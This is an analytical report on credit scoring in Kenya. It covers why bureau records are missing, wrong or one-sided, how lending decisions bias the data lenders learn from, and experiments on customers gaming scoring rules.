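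Creditinfo's records are the best Kenyan evidence on people whom a bureau cannot score. Gwer and colleagues grouped loans by the borrower's bureau score at the time of application, from grade A to grade E, with separate groups for people missing from the database and people with a file but no score. Default was lowest in grades A to C and tended to rise in the lower grades. Both unscored groups defaulted more often than people in grades A to C. The paper's chart of default rates at 60 and 90 days past due stops at 12 percent, so even the unscored groups were well below the product lead's 20 to 30 percent.

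The two sources may be consistent. Banks made most of the loans in the bureau's records, and a bank had approved each of those unscored borrowers on other grounds, often a long history with Safaricom. The bureau's figures therefore describe thin-file customers approved by lenders, who were probably safer than thin-file applicants in general.

### Why a high Gini can go with many defaults

The product lead complained that he had seen scorecards with a reported Gini of 0.80 to 0.85, yet 15 to 30 percent of the loans made with them defaulted. Mwesigwa and colleagues comment that a Gini that high should typically produce default rates of 3 to 6 percent, and infer that the true Gini was probably 0.25 at most.

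That inference does not work, because the Gini measures only how well a score ranks people. The default rate also depends on the share of all applicants who would default and on where the lender sets its cut-off. Suppose two lenders each use the same score to screen 1,000 applicants, and each rejects two thirds of those who would default and two sevenths of those who would repay.

| | 30 percent of applicants would default | 10 percent of applicants would default |
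|---|---|---|
| Would-be defaulters approved | 100 of 300 | 33 of 100 |
| Would-be repayers approved | 500 of 700 | 643 of 900 |
| Default rate among approved | 16.7 percent | 4.9 percent |

The score sorts people equally well in both columns, but one lender's default rate is more than three times the other's. If the score only divided people into "approve" and "reject", its Gini would be 0.38 in both cases.

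At a Gini of 0.80, the share of loans that go bad still depends on who applies and how strict the lender is. If the scores of repayers and defaulters follow bell curves of the same width, a lender that approves 95 percent of would-be repayers will also approve about 43 percent of would-be defaulters. About 16 percent of its loans will then go bad if 30 percent of applicants would default, and about 5 percent if 10 percent would. For a stricter lender that approves 80 percent of would-be repayers, those figures fall to about 8 percent and 2 percent. The claimed 3 to 6 percent is therefore right for only some lenders.

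So the 15 percent the product lead saw could have come from a score that really had a Gini of 0.80. Thirty percent is harder to explain, because with the lenient cut-off it would require nearly half of all applicants to be would-be defaulters. He had good reason to be suspicious, especially as the data scientist considered 0.6 good even for existing customers. A likely explanation is that someone measured the Gini on the data used to build the scorecard, or on customers who were easier to tell apart than new applicants. The South American models lost up to two thirds of their Gini when the researchers tested them on later customers.

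A better score mainly lets a lender reach a given default rate while turning away fewer good borrowers. The table below applies the same bell-curve assumption to a lender that wants to cut its default rate from 20 percent to 10 percent.

| Gini | Applicants approved | Would-be repayers refused |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 22 percent | 75 percent |
| 0.6 | 70 percent | 21 percent |
| 0.8 | 84 percent | 5 percent |

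With a Gini of 0.3, the lender has to refuse three quarters of the people who would have repaid. This helps explain why lenders give new customers tiny loans instead of applying strict cut-offs.

### Recent tests on African data

The *Boosted Score White Paper* (2025), by Creditinfo Kenya and Kamoa, reports the largest recent test of a credit score on Kenyan loans. Kamoa runs an app that matches borrowers with lenders, and the two companies sell the score. They trained it on more than 10 million loans made between October 2023 and October 2024, combining credit bureau records with mobile-wallet and phone data, and held back about a fifth of the data to test it. They counted a loan as bad if the borrower still owed money 90 days after the due date.

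At the recommended cut-off, the new score rejected 47 percent of good customers, and 10.9 percent of the loans it would have approved went bad. Three existing bureau scores had similar bad rates but rejected more good customers. (The paper's definition of "bad rate" could also mean the share of defaulters the score approves, but the paper elsewhere calls the same figure a default rate.) On thin files, the new score had a default rate 25 percent lower than the best existing score's and rejected 19 percent fewer good customers.

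These results suggest that alternative data helps most where bureau data is scarce, but the best score in the comparison still rejected nearly half of the people who would have repaid. How good that is depends on the mix of borrowers. Under the bell-curve assumption, the two figures imply a Gini of about 0.4 if 20 percent of the borrowers tested defaulted, and about 0.2 if 15 percent did. The companies do not say whether the test loans were made after the training loans, so the score may do worse on new customers.

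When a customer's wallet records are missing, a second model estimates their cash flow from their credit history and other behaviour. The score performed 9.3 percent worse with these estimates than with real records. The estimates are likely to be weakest for people who have never borrowed, since the model relies partly on credit history.

More data is not always necessary. Mwesigwa and colleagues cite a study by Shema at a large Rwandan phone company, where a score using only airtime top-ups performed about as well as one using much more customer data.

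*Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (Kanziga, Gaba and Kanamugire, August 2026) reports a much higher Gini, but its African model predicted whether a person had a bank account, not whether they repaid a loan. The model used ten facts about each person, such as age, education, type of job and access to a phone, from surveys of 23,524 people in Kenya, Rwanda, Tanzania and Uganda from 2016 to 2018. It combines a logistic regression with a machine-learning correction trained on the regression's errors.

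The combined model had a Gini of 0.74, against 0.71 for the regression alone. The study treated the third of people in the test with the least education, phone access and formal work as thin-file. For this group, the combined model's Gini was 0.68, against 0.56 for the regression. That gain is uncertain because only about 37 of these 1,559 people had an account.

The paper accepts that having a bank account is different from repaying a loan, but argues that it resembles the lender's earlier decision about whom to consider at all. But whether someone has an account depends partly on whether there is a branch nearby, and many careful borrowers have none. The paper's only default data come from 30,000 credit-card holders in Taiwan, where the model had a Gini of 0.55. Those records included six months of payment history, so the result is closer to a behavioural score than to anything a lender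 could calculate for a first-time borrower.

The paper is still useful because it confirms that a model can rank people well and still predict the wrong probabilities. The plain regression's probabilities were off by about 23 percentage points on average. A simple adjustment cut this error to under 2 points without changing the order of the people, so the Gini stayed at 0.71. A lender that sets its prices or limits from predicted probabilities needs that adjustment as well as a good Gini.

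The paper also examined whose predictions depended most on the machine-learning correction, which is harder to explain to an applicant than a regression. It divides the regression's probability by the sum of that probability and the size of the correction, and calls a prediction opaque if the ratio is below 0.7. By this measure, predictions were opaque for 66 percent of rural people and 48 percent of urban people, and for 68 percent of those with primary education or less and 36 percent of the rest. The measure itself accounts for some of these gaps. If the regression gives someone a 10 percent chance of having an account and the correction is 6 points, the ratio is 10/16, or 0.63, and the prediction counts as opaque. If the model predicted the chance of *not* having an account, the same person would start at 90 percent and the ratio would be 90/96, or 0.94. Groups in which few people have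 accounts will therefore tend to look opaque, even if their corrections are no larger than other people's. The paper acknowledges that the ratio depends on which outcome the model predicts.

None of these African tests covers people whom lenders turned down. To learn how those people would have repaid, a lender has to approve some of them anyway. Tala did this in Kenya, randomly approving 5,023 applicants it had first rejected, according to Zawya's *Digital credit improves Kenyans' financial health despite shortfalls*. *Digital Lending and Financial Well-Being* (2024) used the data to study how the loans affected borrowers' finances. The same data could show how many of the rejected applicants would have repaid.

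## Which records were missing or wrong, and what did that do?

A lender never learns how the applicants it refused would have repaid. Among those it accepted, some have no credit bureau file, while others have one that shows only the loan they failed to repay or includes a stranger's debt. A scoring model cannot detect these gaps and errors by itself, so they affect its scores.

### People with no record

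Morris Maina, who runs the credit bureau TransUnion Kenya, wrote in Capital FM's *The Cost of the Data Gap* (2026) that 43 percent of the country's consumers have thin credit files. His company sells the data that would fill this gap. The share is lowest among Millennials, at 26.6 percent. It is 32.9 percent for the younger Generation Z, 45 percent for Generation X, 64.1 percent for Baby Boomers and 89.6 percent for the generation before them. This fits a market where many young people get their first file from a phone loan. If the 43 percent covers only people already in TransUnion's database, the share of all adults with thin files or none is higher.

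Small businesses are even less likely to appear in credit bureau data. Mwesigwa and colleagues cite a draft report for the World Bank and its private-sector arm, the IFC, which found that the data covered only 40 percent of micro, small and medium-sized businesses. The draft projected that alternative data could raise coverage to 75 percent, but it was still unpublished in July 2025, so outsiders could not check the method behind either figure.

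Many people without a credit file borrow from lenders that no bureau covers. Gwer and colleagues report from the 2021 national survey that informal sources provided 33.4 percent of credit, with women relying on them more than men (38.1 percent against 28.4). An empty file can also be a sign of caution. One practitioner who had built risk models abroad told Mwesigwa and colleagues that, in Kenyan culture, having no formal credit is a good thing.

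The Central Bank widened the gap in credit records in April 2020, when it stopped unregulated digital lenders from reporting to credit bureaus. This kept out records of on-time repayment as well as default, so customers who repaid an unlicensed app lender on time over the next two years did not improve their credit records by doing so.

Most of the harm from an empty credit file falls on careful borrowers, because lenders refuse them or give them a tiny first limit. Lenders also lose some good customers. Gideon Kipyakwai, who heads the Metropol bureau, told a September 2026 convention that both information gaps and a shortage of capital limit access to credit, according to Capital FM's *Financial sector leaders call for better data sharing to expand credit access* (2026).

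### Files that show only failures

Non-bank lenders could report to the bureaus if the Central Bank approved them, and the rules required them to report both good and bad loans. Gwer and colleagues found that weak oversight let most of them send only the bad ones. The lenders had an obvious motive to do so, since the threat of a listing helps a lender collect debts and a good report helps its rivals find its best customers.

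Suppose Achieng, the vegetable seller in the earlier example, takes twelve loans from one of these lenders. She repays eleven on time and falls so far behind on the other that the lender reports her. Her true failure rate is 1 in 12, or about 8 percent, but her file shows one loan and one failure, or 100 percent. It looks the same as the file of someone who borrowed once and repaid nothing.

Reporting only defaults is hardest on regular customers. If equally reliable borrowers each have a 2 percent chance of being listed as a defaulter on any loan, the chance of being listed at least once is 4 percent after two loans, 22 percent after 12, and 64 percent after 50. With full reporting, the customer with 50 loans would have dozens of good records to weigh against a bad one.

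Many lenders made this worse by refusing anyone with a listing. In a discussion under *Digital Credit*, a post by CGAP, a financial-inclusion group at the World Bank, one contributor described lenders who ignored the bureau's score and treated a person who owed one dollar like a person who owed 100. He also said that a file could show a small default at a bank but omit a larger loan repaid to a fintech company.

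Gwer and colleagues counted 1.5 million credit checks on borrowers with a negative record between 2019 and 2023, and 1.05 million of these borrowers then got a new loan. This is good evidence against the popular belief that a negative listing ends all borrowing. But the figure leaves out people who expected a refusal and never applied, and the new loans may have been smaller or more expensive than those the borrowers would have got with a clean record.

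The same study lists 55 unnamed lenders and the number of good and bad records each had at the Creditinfo bureau. The total is close to the number of loans made in the five years, so each record probably stands for one loan. These five lenders show the range.

| Lender | Bad records | Good records | Good records per bad one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider 45 | 177 | 106 | 0.6 |
| Provider 42 | 18,842 | 14,046 | 0.7 |
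| Provider 55 | 2,192,213 | 144,640,704 | 66 |
| Provider 29 | 25 | 35,294 | 1,412 |
| Provider 8 | 0 | 25,964 | none bad |

Gwer and colleagues suggest that high ratios of good to bad loans may come from cautious lending or good credit assessment, but selective reporting could also produce them. Provider 42's records show that 57 percent of its loans went bad. Few lenders could survive that, so it probably left out many good loans. Provider 29's failure rate of 0.07 percent is about 26 times lower than the average for the whole list. It may be an excellent lender, or it may not have reported all its failures.

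A model trained on all these records would learn providers' reporting habits as well as borrowers' risk of default. For example, if Provider 42's customers are mostly market traders, the model would learn that traders default often and give lower scores to traders who apply elsewhere.

Some people got bad records over unpaid fees rather than failed loans. Gwer and colleagues note that banks had wrongly listed people for unpaid account charges. Other customers had repaid what they borrowed but missed a leftover fee.

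### Records that belong to someone else

Lenders usually identify a borrower by phone number, national identity number or both, and either can lead to the wrong person.

A Safaricom line expires after 120 days without use, counted from when the last top-up expires, according to *Kenyan Court Blocks Telcos From Reassigning Phone Numbers Without Original Owner's Consent* (Sakwa, 2026). The company can then give the number to a new customer. An engineering manager who had worked at a large phone company told Mwesigwa and colleagues about a number that had had six or seven owners, most of whom had taken digital loans, and said that lenders often fail to track such changes. The researchers conclude that a new owner can end up with an old owner's loan, and even with the listing.

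Some borrowers abandon their phone numbers on purpose. Nation reported, using data from the communications regulator, that nearly 100,000 disabled or threw away their SIM cards after the Central Bank barred digital lenders from the credit bureaus. Counts of disabled lines do not show why people stopped using them, so the link to debt is partly a guess.

M-Shwari's operators deny that people who buy recycled phone numbers inherit the previous owners' loans. Techweez (2026) reported in February that M-Shwari records each loan against the borrower's national identity number and can pursue it through any line the borrower registers later. Business Radar added that M-Shwari's credit bureau listings also follow the identity number, so a person who buys a recycled line owes nothing for earlier loans. Some users had still received reminders about loans they had never taken. A recycled number should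 therefore bring M-Shwari users unwanted messages but no listing. The more serious harm is likely at lenders that look people up by phone number alone, but Mwesigwa and colleagues do not say how common it is.

JURIST's *High Court bars recycling of dormant phone numbers without consent* (2026) reports that the High Court ruled on recycled numbers on 19 March 2026, in a case brought by a prisoner. According to Sakwa, the judge ruled that before reassigning a number, the company must get the previous owner's informed consent, give public notice, wait, and verify that the owner cannot be found or has given the number up. It must also stop the new holder from receiving the old owner's messages and financial alerts. The judge gave the Attorney General six months to put safeguards in place. These conditions protect the previous owner's privacy and should stop misdirected reminders, but they do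 not require lenders to clear old debts from their records of a number.

Tying debts to identity numbers protects people who buy recycled phone numbers, but it exposes anyone whose identity number a fraudster has used. The Star (2021) reported on a woman whose loan application failed because a bureau had listed her for an unpaid loan of KSh 4,500 from Family Bank's phone service. She said someone had used her identity card to register a SIM card without her permission, and that the bank told her she would have to repay the loan before it could remove the listing.

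Bonface Wachira described much the same thing in the High Court of Kenya's *Wachira v Safaricom Company Limited* (2024). A bank refused him a loan in March 2020 because TransUnion had listed him as a defaulter. He traced the listing to app loans taken on a line that Safaricom had registered under his identity number, and sued the company. The court dismissed his claim more than four years after the bank refused the loan. It noted that registering a SIM card did not involve fingerprints and that a third party with his identity details may have registered the line, but it found no proof that Safaricom had been negligent. It said his complaint belonged with the lenders and the credit bureaus.

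According to the International Rescue Committee's *Kenyan Government Tells Refugees to Stop Using SIM Cards*, many refugees used lines registered with borrowed Kenyan identity cards until regulations in 2025 let them register with their own refugee cards. Any payment history or default on those lines would have counted towards someone else's credit score.

Moonshot's fraud rule for handsets that send many loan applications can also catch honest people who share a phone. Mwesigwa and colleagues point out that these are often the people lenders say they want to reach. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 applicants are fraudsters and the rule catches 90 of them. If 5 percent of the 9,900 honest applicants also trigger it by sharing phones, the rule flags 495 honest people, who make up 85 percent of everyone flagged. These numbers are invented, but most of the people flagged will be honest whenever sharing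 is much more common than fraud. Lenders can reduce the harm by asking flagged applicants for another check instead of refusing them.

### Bureaus that disagree

The three bureaus can hold different records on the same person. They began collecting at different times, since TransUnion got its licence in 2010, Metropol in 2011 and Creditinfo in 2015. Regulated lenders must now report to all three, and more than 2,000 unregulated credit providers also have approval to report. Each bureau checks what it receives and rejects submissions that break the rules. If one bureau rejects the submission that records a borrower's last payment, its file will still show the debt, while a lender that uses a different bureau may see the loan repaid in full.

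CGAP described a survey from around 2017 in which 420 Kenyan digital borrowers received their credit histories by text message. Ninety-two, or 22 percent, said that parts were wrong or missing. Only about 9 percent had ever looked at their history before, so most errors would have gone unnoticed. People can misremember their loans or dispute true ones, so 22 percent is a rough measure of the error rate. CGAP also reported that 86 percent of the discrepancies concerned digital credit. That does not show that digital records were worse, because most loans on file were probably digital, as 97 percent were in Creditinfo's later data.

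Monthly reporting also left gaps. CGAP pointed out that it is too slow for loans that last seven days. A borrower could take loans from several lenders in a week before any of them saw the other loans. Daily reporting of mobile loans should now prevent this, if lenders comply.

### What a blank means

Lenders also leave parts of the form empty. Gwer and colleagues counted accounts in default at Creditinfo by status, such as "written off", "dormant" or "under legal action". Their quarterly counts add up to 24 percent written off and 75 percent "not specified", although they say that about half had been written off. The unspecified share ranged from 49 percent in early 2023 to 99.9 percent in late 2020, when lenders marked 2,301 of 5.2 million accounts as written off. Borrowers' circumstances cannot have changed that much, so lenders must have changed what they filled in. A model that defined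 default as a write-off would have found almost no defaults in late 2020.

A missing record can still help predict repayment if the reason it is missing is related to risk. In another invented example, 1,000 applicants have no bureau file: 600 have never borrowed, 300 have repaid lenders that do not report, and 100 have defaulted on such lenders. If 10, 5 and 40 percent of these groups, respectively, would default on a new loan, the lender should expect 115 defaults, or 11.5 percent. If the default rate is 4 percent for people with clean files and 25 percent for people in the worst grade, applicants with no file fall between the two.

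| How the lender treats the blank | Default rate it predicts | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| As zero late payments | 4 percent | It lends too much and loses money |
| As a bad record | 25 percent | It refuses 885 people who would have repaid |
| As a category of its own | 11.5 percent | It is right on average, but gives all three groups the same score |

Filling a blank with zero can also hurt the applicant. Zero late payments makes a person look like a perfect borrower, but zero income makes someone who is paid in cash look destitute. So a builder has to ask what each missing value means before choosing what to put there.

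A separate category is the best of the three options, but it works only while the reasons records are blank stay the same. After the Central Bank's 2020 ban, some defaults that would have appeared in credit bureau records no longer did. If 200 people with a 40 percent default rate joined the 1,000 above, the group's rate would rise to about 16 percent. A lender still using 11.5 percent would underestimate the risk until it updated its model.

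The higher default rates of unscored borrowers in Creditinfo's records suggest that zero is the wrong choice in Kenya.

### Why a better algorithm may not help

In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) tested whether better modelling can make up for thin files. They combined TransUnion's US credit records for 50 million people with data on mortgages, income and ethnicity. They measured the risk of rejected mortgage applicants by whether those applicants defaulted on other debts, such as car loans. A widely used credit score predicted default less well for minority and low-income applicants, with an AUC 7 to 9 percent lower than for others.

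They then tested whether the model caused the gap, for instance because one formula suited the majority better. They trained separate models for each group, gave disadvantaged groups more weight in training, and tried machine learning on hundreds of features, but none of these did much to close the gap. Differences in the credit files, such as fewer loans, shorter histories and less variety of debt, explained about half of it. Most of the rest was among people with no past default on file, which the researchers attributed partly to differences in how lenders report defaults and partly to some groups being harder to predict.

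Noise in a score costs good borrowers even when the lender uses it correctly. A careful lender will trust a noisy score less and move its estimate towards the average for the group:

estimate = average + r × (score − average)

Here r is the variance of people's true risk divided by the sum of that variance and the noise variance. If the noise variance for well-documented applicants is a quarter of the risk variance, r is 0.8. Blattner and Nelson estimated that the noise for minority applicants had a standard deviation 2.2 times as large, which makes its variance 4.84 times as large and lowers r to about 0.45. Suppose both groups have the same average score, and one applicant from each scores ten points above it. The lender treats the well-documented applicant as 8 points above the average and the minority applicant as about 4.5. If its cut-off is 6 points above the average, it accepts the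 first and refuses the second, although they have the same score.

By one estimate, making scores equally precise would cut the gaps in mortgage approval by up to about half. Nearly half of the extra approvals for minority applicants would go to people lenders had wrongly rejected.

American mortgages are very different from Kenyan phone loans, and most American files contain much more information, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over. The general argument probably does, because an algorithm cannot recover information that nobody recorded. New data can add information, as phone records did in the South American test, but phone records help least where they are sparse too, as they are for Achieng.

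### Men's and women's records

Men received 61 percent of the new loans in Creditinfo's 2019 to 2023 records. Gwer and colleagues say men borrowed "almost twice" as much by value as women, but adding up their yearly figures gives about 2.4 times as much. Men borrowed KSh 421 billion more than women in 2019 and KSh 356 billion more in 2023. These sums include large bank loans as well as digital ones.

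Women took 39 percent of the loans and made up about 36 percent of new negative listings, so their rate of listings per loan was close to men's. That rate is a fairer comparison than the share of listings, which Gwer and colleagues take as evidence that women repay better. The table recalculates the rates from the study's counts because the study's printed percentages for 2020 do not match those counts.

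| Year | New listings per 100 loans, men | New listings per 100 loans, women |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| 2020 | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| 2021 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 2022 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| 2023 | 1.6 | 1.3 |

Women's default figures were slightly better than men's from 2021, after lenders had stopped reporting defaults below KSh 1,000. Women's loans were smaller on average, so a larger share of their defaults probably fell below that limit and went unreported. This could explain some or all of the difference.

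The data show that lenders had no good reason to regard the women they approved as worse risks than the men, but not how many women applied, how much they asked for or how many were refused. They therefore do not fully support Gwer and colleagues' conclusion that the large differences in lending should not exist, or their counting the whole gap of nearly KSh 2 trillion as loans that "deserving yet underserved" women should have had. Women may have had lower recorded incomes or smaller phone histories, and many may have preferred to borrow from their groups. Any of these could produce the gap even if lenders applied the same standard to women and men, although a model that gives low limits to people with thin records would still put more women at a disadvantage.

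Similar listing rates also don't prove that lenders treated men and women alike. A lender could demand much stronger evidence from women near its cut-off, and the averages could still look the same if most of its customers, men and women, were safe enough. The test is whether women who only just qualified defaulted less than men who did. Blattner and Nelson studied such borrowers in the United States by looking at the period just before regulators' examinations, when banks approve more applicants than usual. Kevin Mutiso proposed in allAfrica that lenders should demand error rates for each group of customers. This would help, but a lender can only calculate them for the people it approved. To test for bias, it would also need approval rates for men and women with similar records, and repayment data on some of the people it would normally refuse.

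## How did lending decisions change the data lenders learned from?

A lender trains its next model on the results of its past decisions. Only approved loans add repayment records to its data. Customers also notice which habits bring bigger limits and change their behavior. Both are feedback loops, in which a model's decisions alter the data the lender later uses to judge or retrain it.

Evidence from Kenya directly shows that lenders made small loans to collect repayment data, that customers changed their behaviour to raise their loan limits, and that people held loans from several lenders at once. Two other effects are mostly inferred: that refusals kept the models from learning which rejected applicants would have repaid, and that borrowers using new loans to repay old ones made repayment records misleadingly good.

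### Refusals that later data cannot correct

A lender learns whether applicants repay or default only if it lends to them, so its data has no outcomes for the people it refused. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. A label is the outcome a model learns to predict, here "repaid" or "defaulted".

Suppose a lender is considering loans to motorcycle taxi riders. In truth 75 percent of them would repay, and the lender needs 70 percent to make money once it counts the profit from repeat customers. It makes 20 trial loans. On average 15 riders will repay, but the number varies by luck. The chance that 13 or fewer repay is

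P(X ≤ 13) = Σ C(20, k) × 0.75ᵏ × 0.25²⁰⁻ᵏ, summed over k from 0 to 13, which is about 0.21.

Thirteen out of 20 is 65 percent, so about one time in five the lender will decide that riders are bad risks and stop lending to them. Without new loans to riders, it never finds out that it was wrong.

| Trial loans | Chance that fewer than 70 percent repay |
|---|---|
| 20 | 21 percent |
| 100 | 10 percent |
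| 500 | under 1 percent |

Lenders tend to correct the mistake of lending to a group that repays too rarely. If only 65 percent of riders would repay, 20 trial loans have a 42 percent chance of showing a repayment rate of 70 percent or better, in which case the lender will keep lending. But further loans produce more data, and after 500 loans the chance of still seeing at least 70 percent is about 1 percent. So the mistakes that last are mostly refusals of people who would have repaid.

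This harms small groups most. A lender that has made 500 loans to salaried workers and 20 to riders will almost certainly judge the workers correctly, but it has a one in five chance of wrongly excluding the riders, even if both groups repay equally well. If it made 20 loans to each of 50 such groups, it would wrongly exclude about 11 of them. Few lenders ban an occupation outright, but a scorecard can have the same effect by deducting enough points to put most riders below the cut-off.

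Refusals can also make a risky group look safe. Suppose 1,000 applicants rarely use M-Pesa. Of these, 200 have a salary paid into a bank account, and 95 percent of them would repay, compared with 65 percent of the other 800. The lender approves only the salaried applicants, so its records show that 95 percent of people who rarely use M-Pesa repay. If it later builds a model from those records without salary data, the model will predict a 95 percent repayment rate for all 1,000 applicants, when the true rate is 71 percent.

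The best Kenyan evidence on good borrowers whom lenders overlook is M-Shwari's experiment with customers whom its existing scorecard would have rejected. The experiment led the bank to offer credit limits to another million people. It does not show that the bank had ever stopped lending to a group after a run of bad luck, as in the riders example.

### Estimating how refused applicants would have repaid

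Lenders can try to estimate whether refused applicants would have repaid, which credit analysts call reject inference. One method gives extra weight to approved applicants who resemble the refused ones. In the M-Pesa example, the lender approved 200 of 1,000 applicants, so each approved applicant would count five times. The method would then estimate that 950 of the 1,000 would repay, when only 710 would. The estimate is too high because salary affected both who got a loan and who repaid. Adding salary to the model does not solve this, because the lender has no repayment results for anyone without a salary.

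Another method assumes that refused applicants default more often than approved people with similar scores, perhaps twice as often. In the example, this would raise the assumed default rate of the 800 from 5 percent to 10 percent, but the true rate is 35 percent. The multiplier is a guess that the lender has no repayment records to check.

A lender can also look up how the people it refused repaid other lenders, as Blattner and Nelson did with American mortgage applicants. In Kenya, this would miss loans from the many lenders that did not report to credit bureaus. It would cover only people whom another lender had approved, and they are probably safer borrowers than the others the first lender refused.

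Random approvals avoid these assumptions. Suppose a lender refuses 10,000 applicants in a month, picks 200 of them by lottery and lends each KSh 1,000. If 130 repay, the lender can estimate that about 65 percent of all 10,000 would have repaid, give or take 7 percentage points. When it retrains its model, it can count each of the 200 results 50 times to represent the full 10,000. At a fee of 7.5 percent, the experiment would cost about KSh 60,000 if the defaulters paid nothing. Tala did this on a much larger scale in Kenya when it randomly approved 5,023 rejected applicants.

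A lender with a sample of 200 would still learn little about smaller groups within it, such as riders if there were only ten. It could limit the lottery to people just below its cut-off, where a better model is most likely to change the decision, but it would then learn nothing about everyone else. The results also apply only to loans of that size at that time.

The 70 people who default are also harmed, because they are left with a debt, collection calls and possibly a negative listing. The lender could promise not to list them, but if the threat of a listing makes some people repay, the experiment would then underestimate how many would repay an ordinary loan.

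### Small first loans as tests

Most Kenyan lenders test new customers by giving them tiny loans rather than by choosing borrowers through a lottery. One bank product lead expected 20 to 30 percent of new mass-market borrowers to default, but told Mwesigwa and colleagues that those who repay once tend to keep repaying. He said that even a lender with many good customers must "keep mining new customers".

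Keeping the first loan small makes it affordable to test whether a customer will repay. For customers like Achieng, the vegetable seller with a 72 percent chance of repaying, two later loans would cover the expected loss on a first loan of KSh 300, while a first loan of KSh 1,000 would require six.

A lender can recover the loss on a failed test loan from other customers' fees, but the borrower can be left with a negative credit listing that is hard to clear. MicroSave's *Making Digital Credit Truly Responsible* (2019) reported that clearing a listing required a request in person at the credit bureau and a fee of 22 dollars, about seven times the value of a KSh 300 loan. It found that this was turning away some potentially reliable customers, so lenders could not collect data on whether those customers would repay.

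Lenders have since stopped reporting defaults below KSh 1,000. This protects people who default on the smallest trial loans, but lenders can no longer see that another lender has already tested the same person, so several may each lose KSh 300 on that person.

Small test loans can also mislead lenders. Some of the people with large cash flows who did not bother to repay Moonshot's KSh 500 loans might have repaid KSh 50,000. Conversely, a borrower may repay KSh 300 because doing so unlocks KSh 3,000. Once her limit stops rising, she loses that reason to repay, so her earlier record may overstate how likely she is to do so.

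### Customers who learn what raises their limits

MicroSave found that customers understood what increased their limits. They saved regularly, borrowed often and repaid early, and business owners had the most success. Some of M-Shwari's first customers were already experimenting in 2013.

Borrowers who change their behavior to get a bigger loan aren't always cheating. Someone who saves KSh 500 a month for this reason is better able to repay the loan, unlike someone who passes the same money back and forth with a friend.

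In the earlier scorecard example, borrowers who used M-Pesa on 16 or more days a month defaulted 13 percent of the time, against 33 percent for those who used it on five days or fewer. If half of the 1,800 people in the lowest range learned the rule and faked activity by sending small sums on most days, they would move into the top range but be no more likely to repay, so the model would underestimate their risk.

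| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowers in the top range | 4,600 | 5,500 |
| Default rate in the top range | 13 percent | 16 percent |
| Weight of evidence for the top range | +0.51 | +0.25 |

Until the lender retrains its model, it will treat 900 people with a 33 percent default rate as if their rate were 13 percent. When it does retrain, the top range will be worth half as many points, and traders who really do business every day will lose points because of what other people did.

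A data scientist at a large bank told Mwesigwa and colleagues that the bank's customers had learned that high balances and frequent account use raised their loan limits. The bank added other features to the score so that a customer's limit could rise only by a certain percentage, however often she did this. The cap reduces the bank's losses but may also hold back a customer whose business is growing quickly.

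Fraudsters can do much more damage than ordinary customers. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, retell a Bloomberg story about a man who spent months using 30 SIM cards to study an African lender's approvals, then took 30,000 dollars from it in a day and disappeared.

### A field experiment on gaming in Nairobi

Lenders often say they keep scores secret to prevent gaming. Björkegren and colleagues tested how much disclosure harms a model's performance, and whether designing the model to account for gaming can reduce the harm. They recruited 1,557 adults with smartphones in Nairobi and installed an app that recorded over 1,000 features of how each person used the phone. Financial regulations prevented them from making real loans, so the app paid people according to what it predicted about them, such as their income. The average weekly payment was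 about the size of a typical digital loan in Kenya at the time.

In some weeks, participants got the same payment whatever they did, which showed how they normally used their phones. In others, the app paid each person for changing one randomly chosen behaviour, for example KSh 12 for every incoming call. The researchers could then measure how easily people changed each behaviour. An extra cent per text led to about 25 more texts a week, but an extra cent for each different person called during working hours added only half a person.

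They turned these responses into a cost of gaming for each behaviour. Suppose a person normally sends x₀ texts a week, the rule pays β cents per text, and changing her habits costs her (c/2)(x − x₀)² cents. She does best by sending

x = x₀ + β/c

texts. For outgoing texts, the estimated c was 0.035. High earners sent fewer texts, so the standard rule for predicting income deducted 0.395 cents for each one. The formula predicts that someone who knows this rule will send about 11 fewer texts a week.

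If everyone cut the same number of texts, the researchers could adjust for it, but people at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy to change their behaviour as those at the 10th. Once the rule rewards sending fewer texts, a low count may reflect a high income or just skill at gaming the rule.

The standard rule chose weights that best fitted people's normal behaviour and did not account for how they would respond to those weights. The robust rule chose weights that would best fit their behaviour after they had responded. For income, the robust rule cut the deduction for outgoing texts from 0.395 to 0.107 cents and replaced incoming texts with evening texts, which were harder to manipulate. It kept most of the weight on outgoing calls.

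In the last stage, the researchers randomly assigned people to a standard or a robust rule, and either told them the rule or kept it secret. The targets included income, intelligence, marital status and phone activity. An online appendix by Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026), also titled *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, gives one disclosed rule: a base payment of KSh 200, minus KSh 1 for every ten texts sent, minus KSh 1 for every ten evening texts, plus KSh 5 for every ten calls made. Participants also got a calculator that showed what they would earn.

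The table gives the typical error in dollars, which is the gap between what the app paid people and what it would have paid if it had known their real characteristics.

| | Standard rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Rule kept secret | 3.78 | 3.71 |
| Rule disclosed | 4.64 | 4.13 |

Disclosing the standard rule increased its error by 23 percent. The robust rule, when disclosed, had an error only 9.3 percent higher than that of the secret standard rule. The difference between the two disclosed rules was statistically significant across all targets together (p = 0.021), but not for income alone.

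The experiment is strong evidence that ordinary phone users in Kenya will change their behaviour to suit a rule they can see, but weaker evidence about lending. The predictions were poor even without gaming, since phone use explained only about 3 percent of the variation in income. The predicted traits were also fixed, whereas a borrower who saves more to raise her score may really become a better risk. And participants could keep what they earned, while a borrower must repay, so a loan of the same size may give people less reason to game the rule.

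Secrecy protected the rules over these short periods. When participants did not know the rule, 38.5 percent of the estimated changes in behaviour were in the direction it rewarded, compared with 75.4 percent when they knew it. A borrower who has months to see which habits raise her credit limit will probably learn more than these participants could in a few weeks.

In simulations by Björkegren and colleagues, dropping every feature that people can easily change sometimes threw away useful information. A phone's average battery level, for example, was among the best predictors and also among the easiest to change. The robust method could still use such features by giving them less weight, but a lender would first need to measure how easily customers can change each one. When the researchers instead asked 171 people to guess, the guesses had a correlation of only 0.30 with the experimental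 results. In simulation, rules built on the guesses still predicted income much better than the standard rule did, and intelligence about as well.

### Loans that repay other loans

MicroSave reported that 62 percent of digital borrowers had more than one digital loan. It suggested that loan limits were too low to meet people's needs and that short repayment periods pushed them to take new loans to repay old ones. If so, the small loans that lenders use to test borrowers encourage people to borrow from several lenders, which makes the test results harder to interpret.

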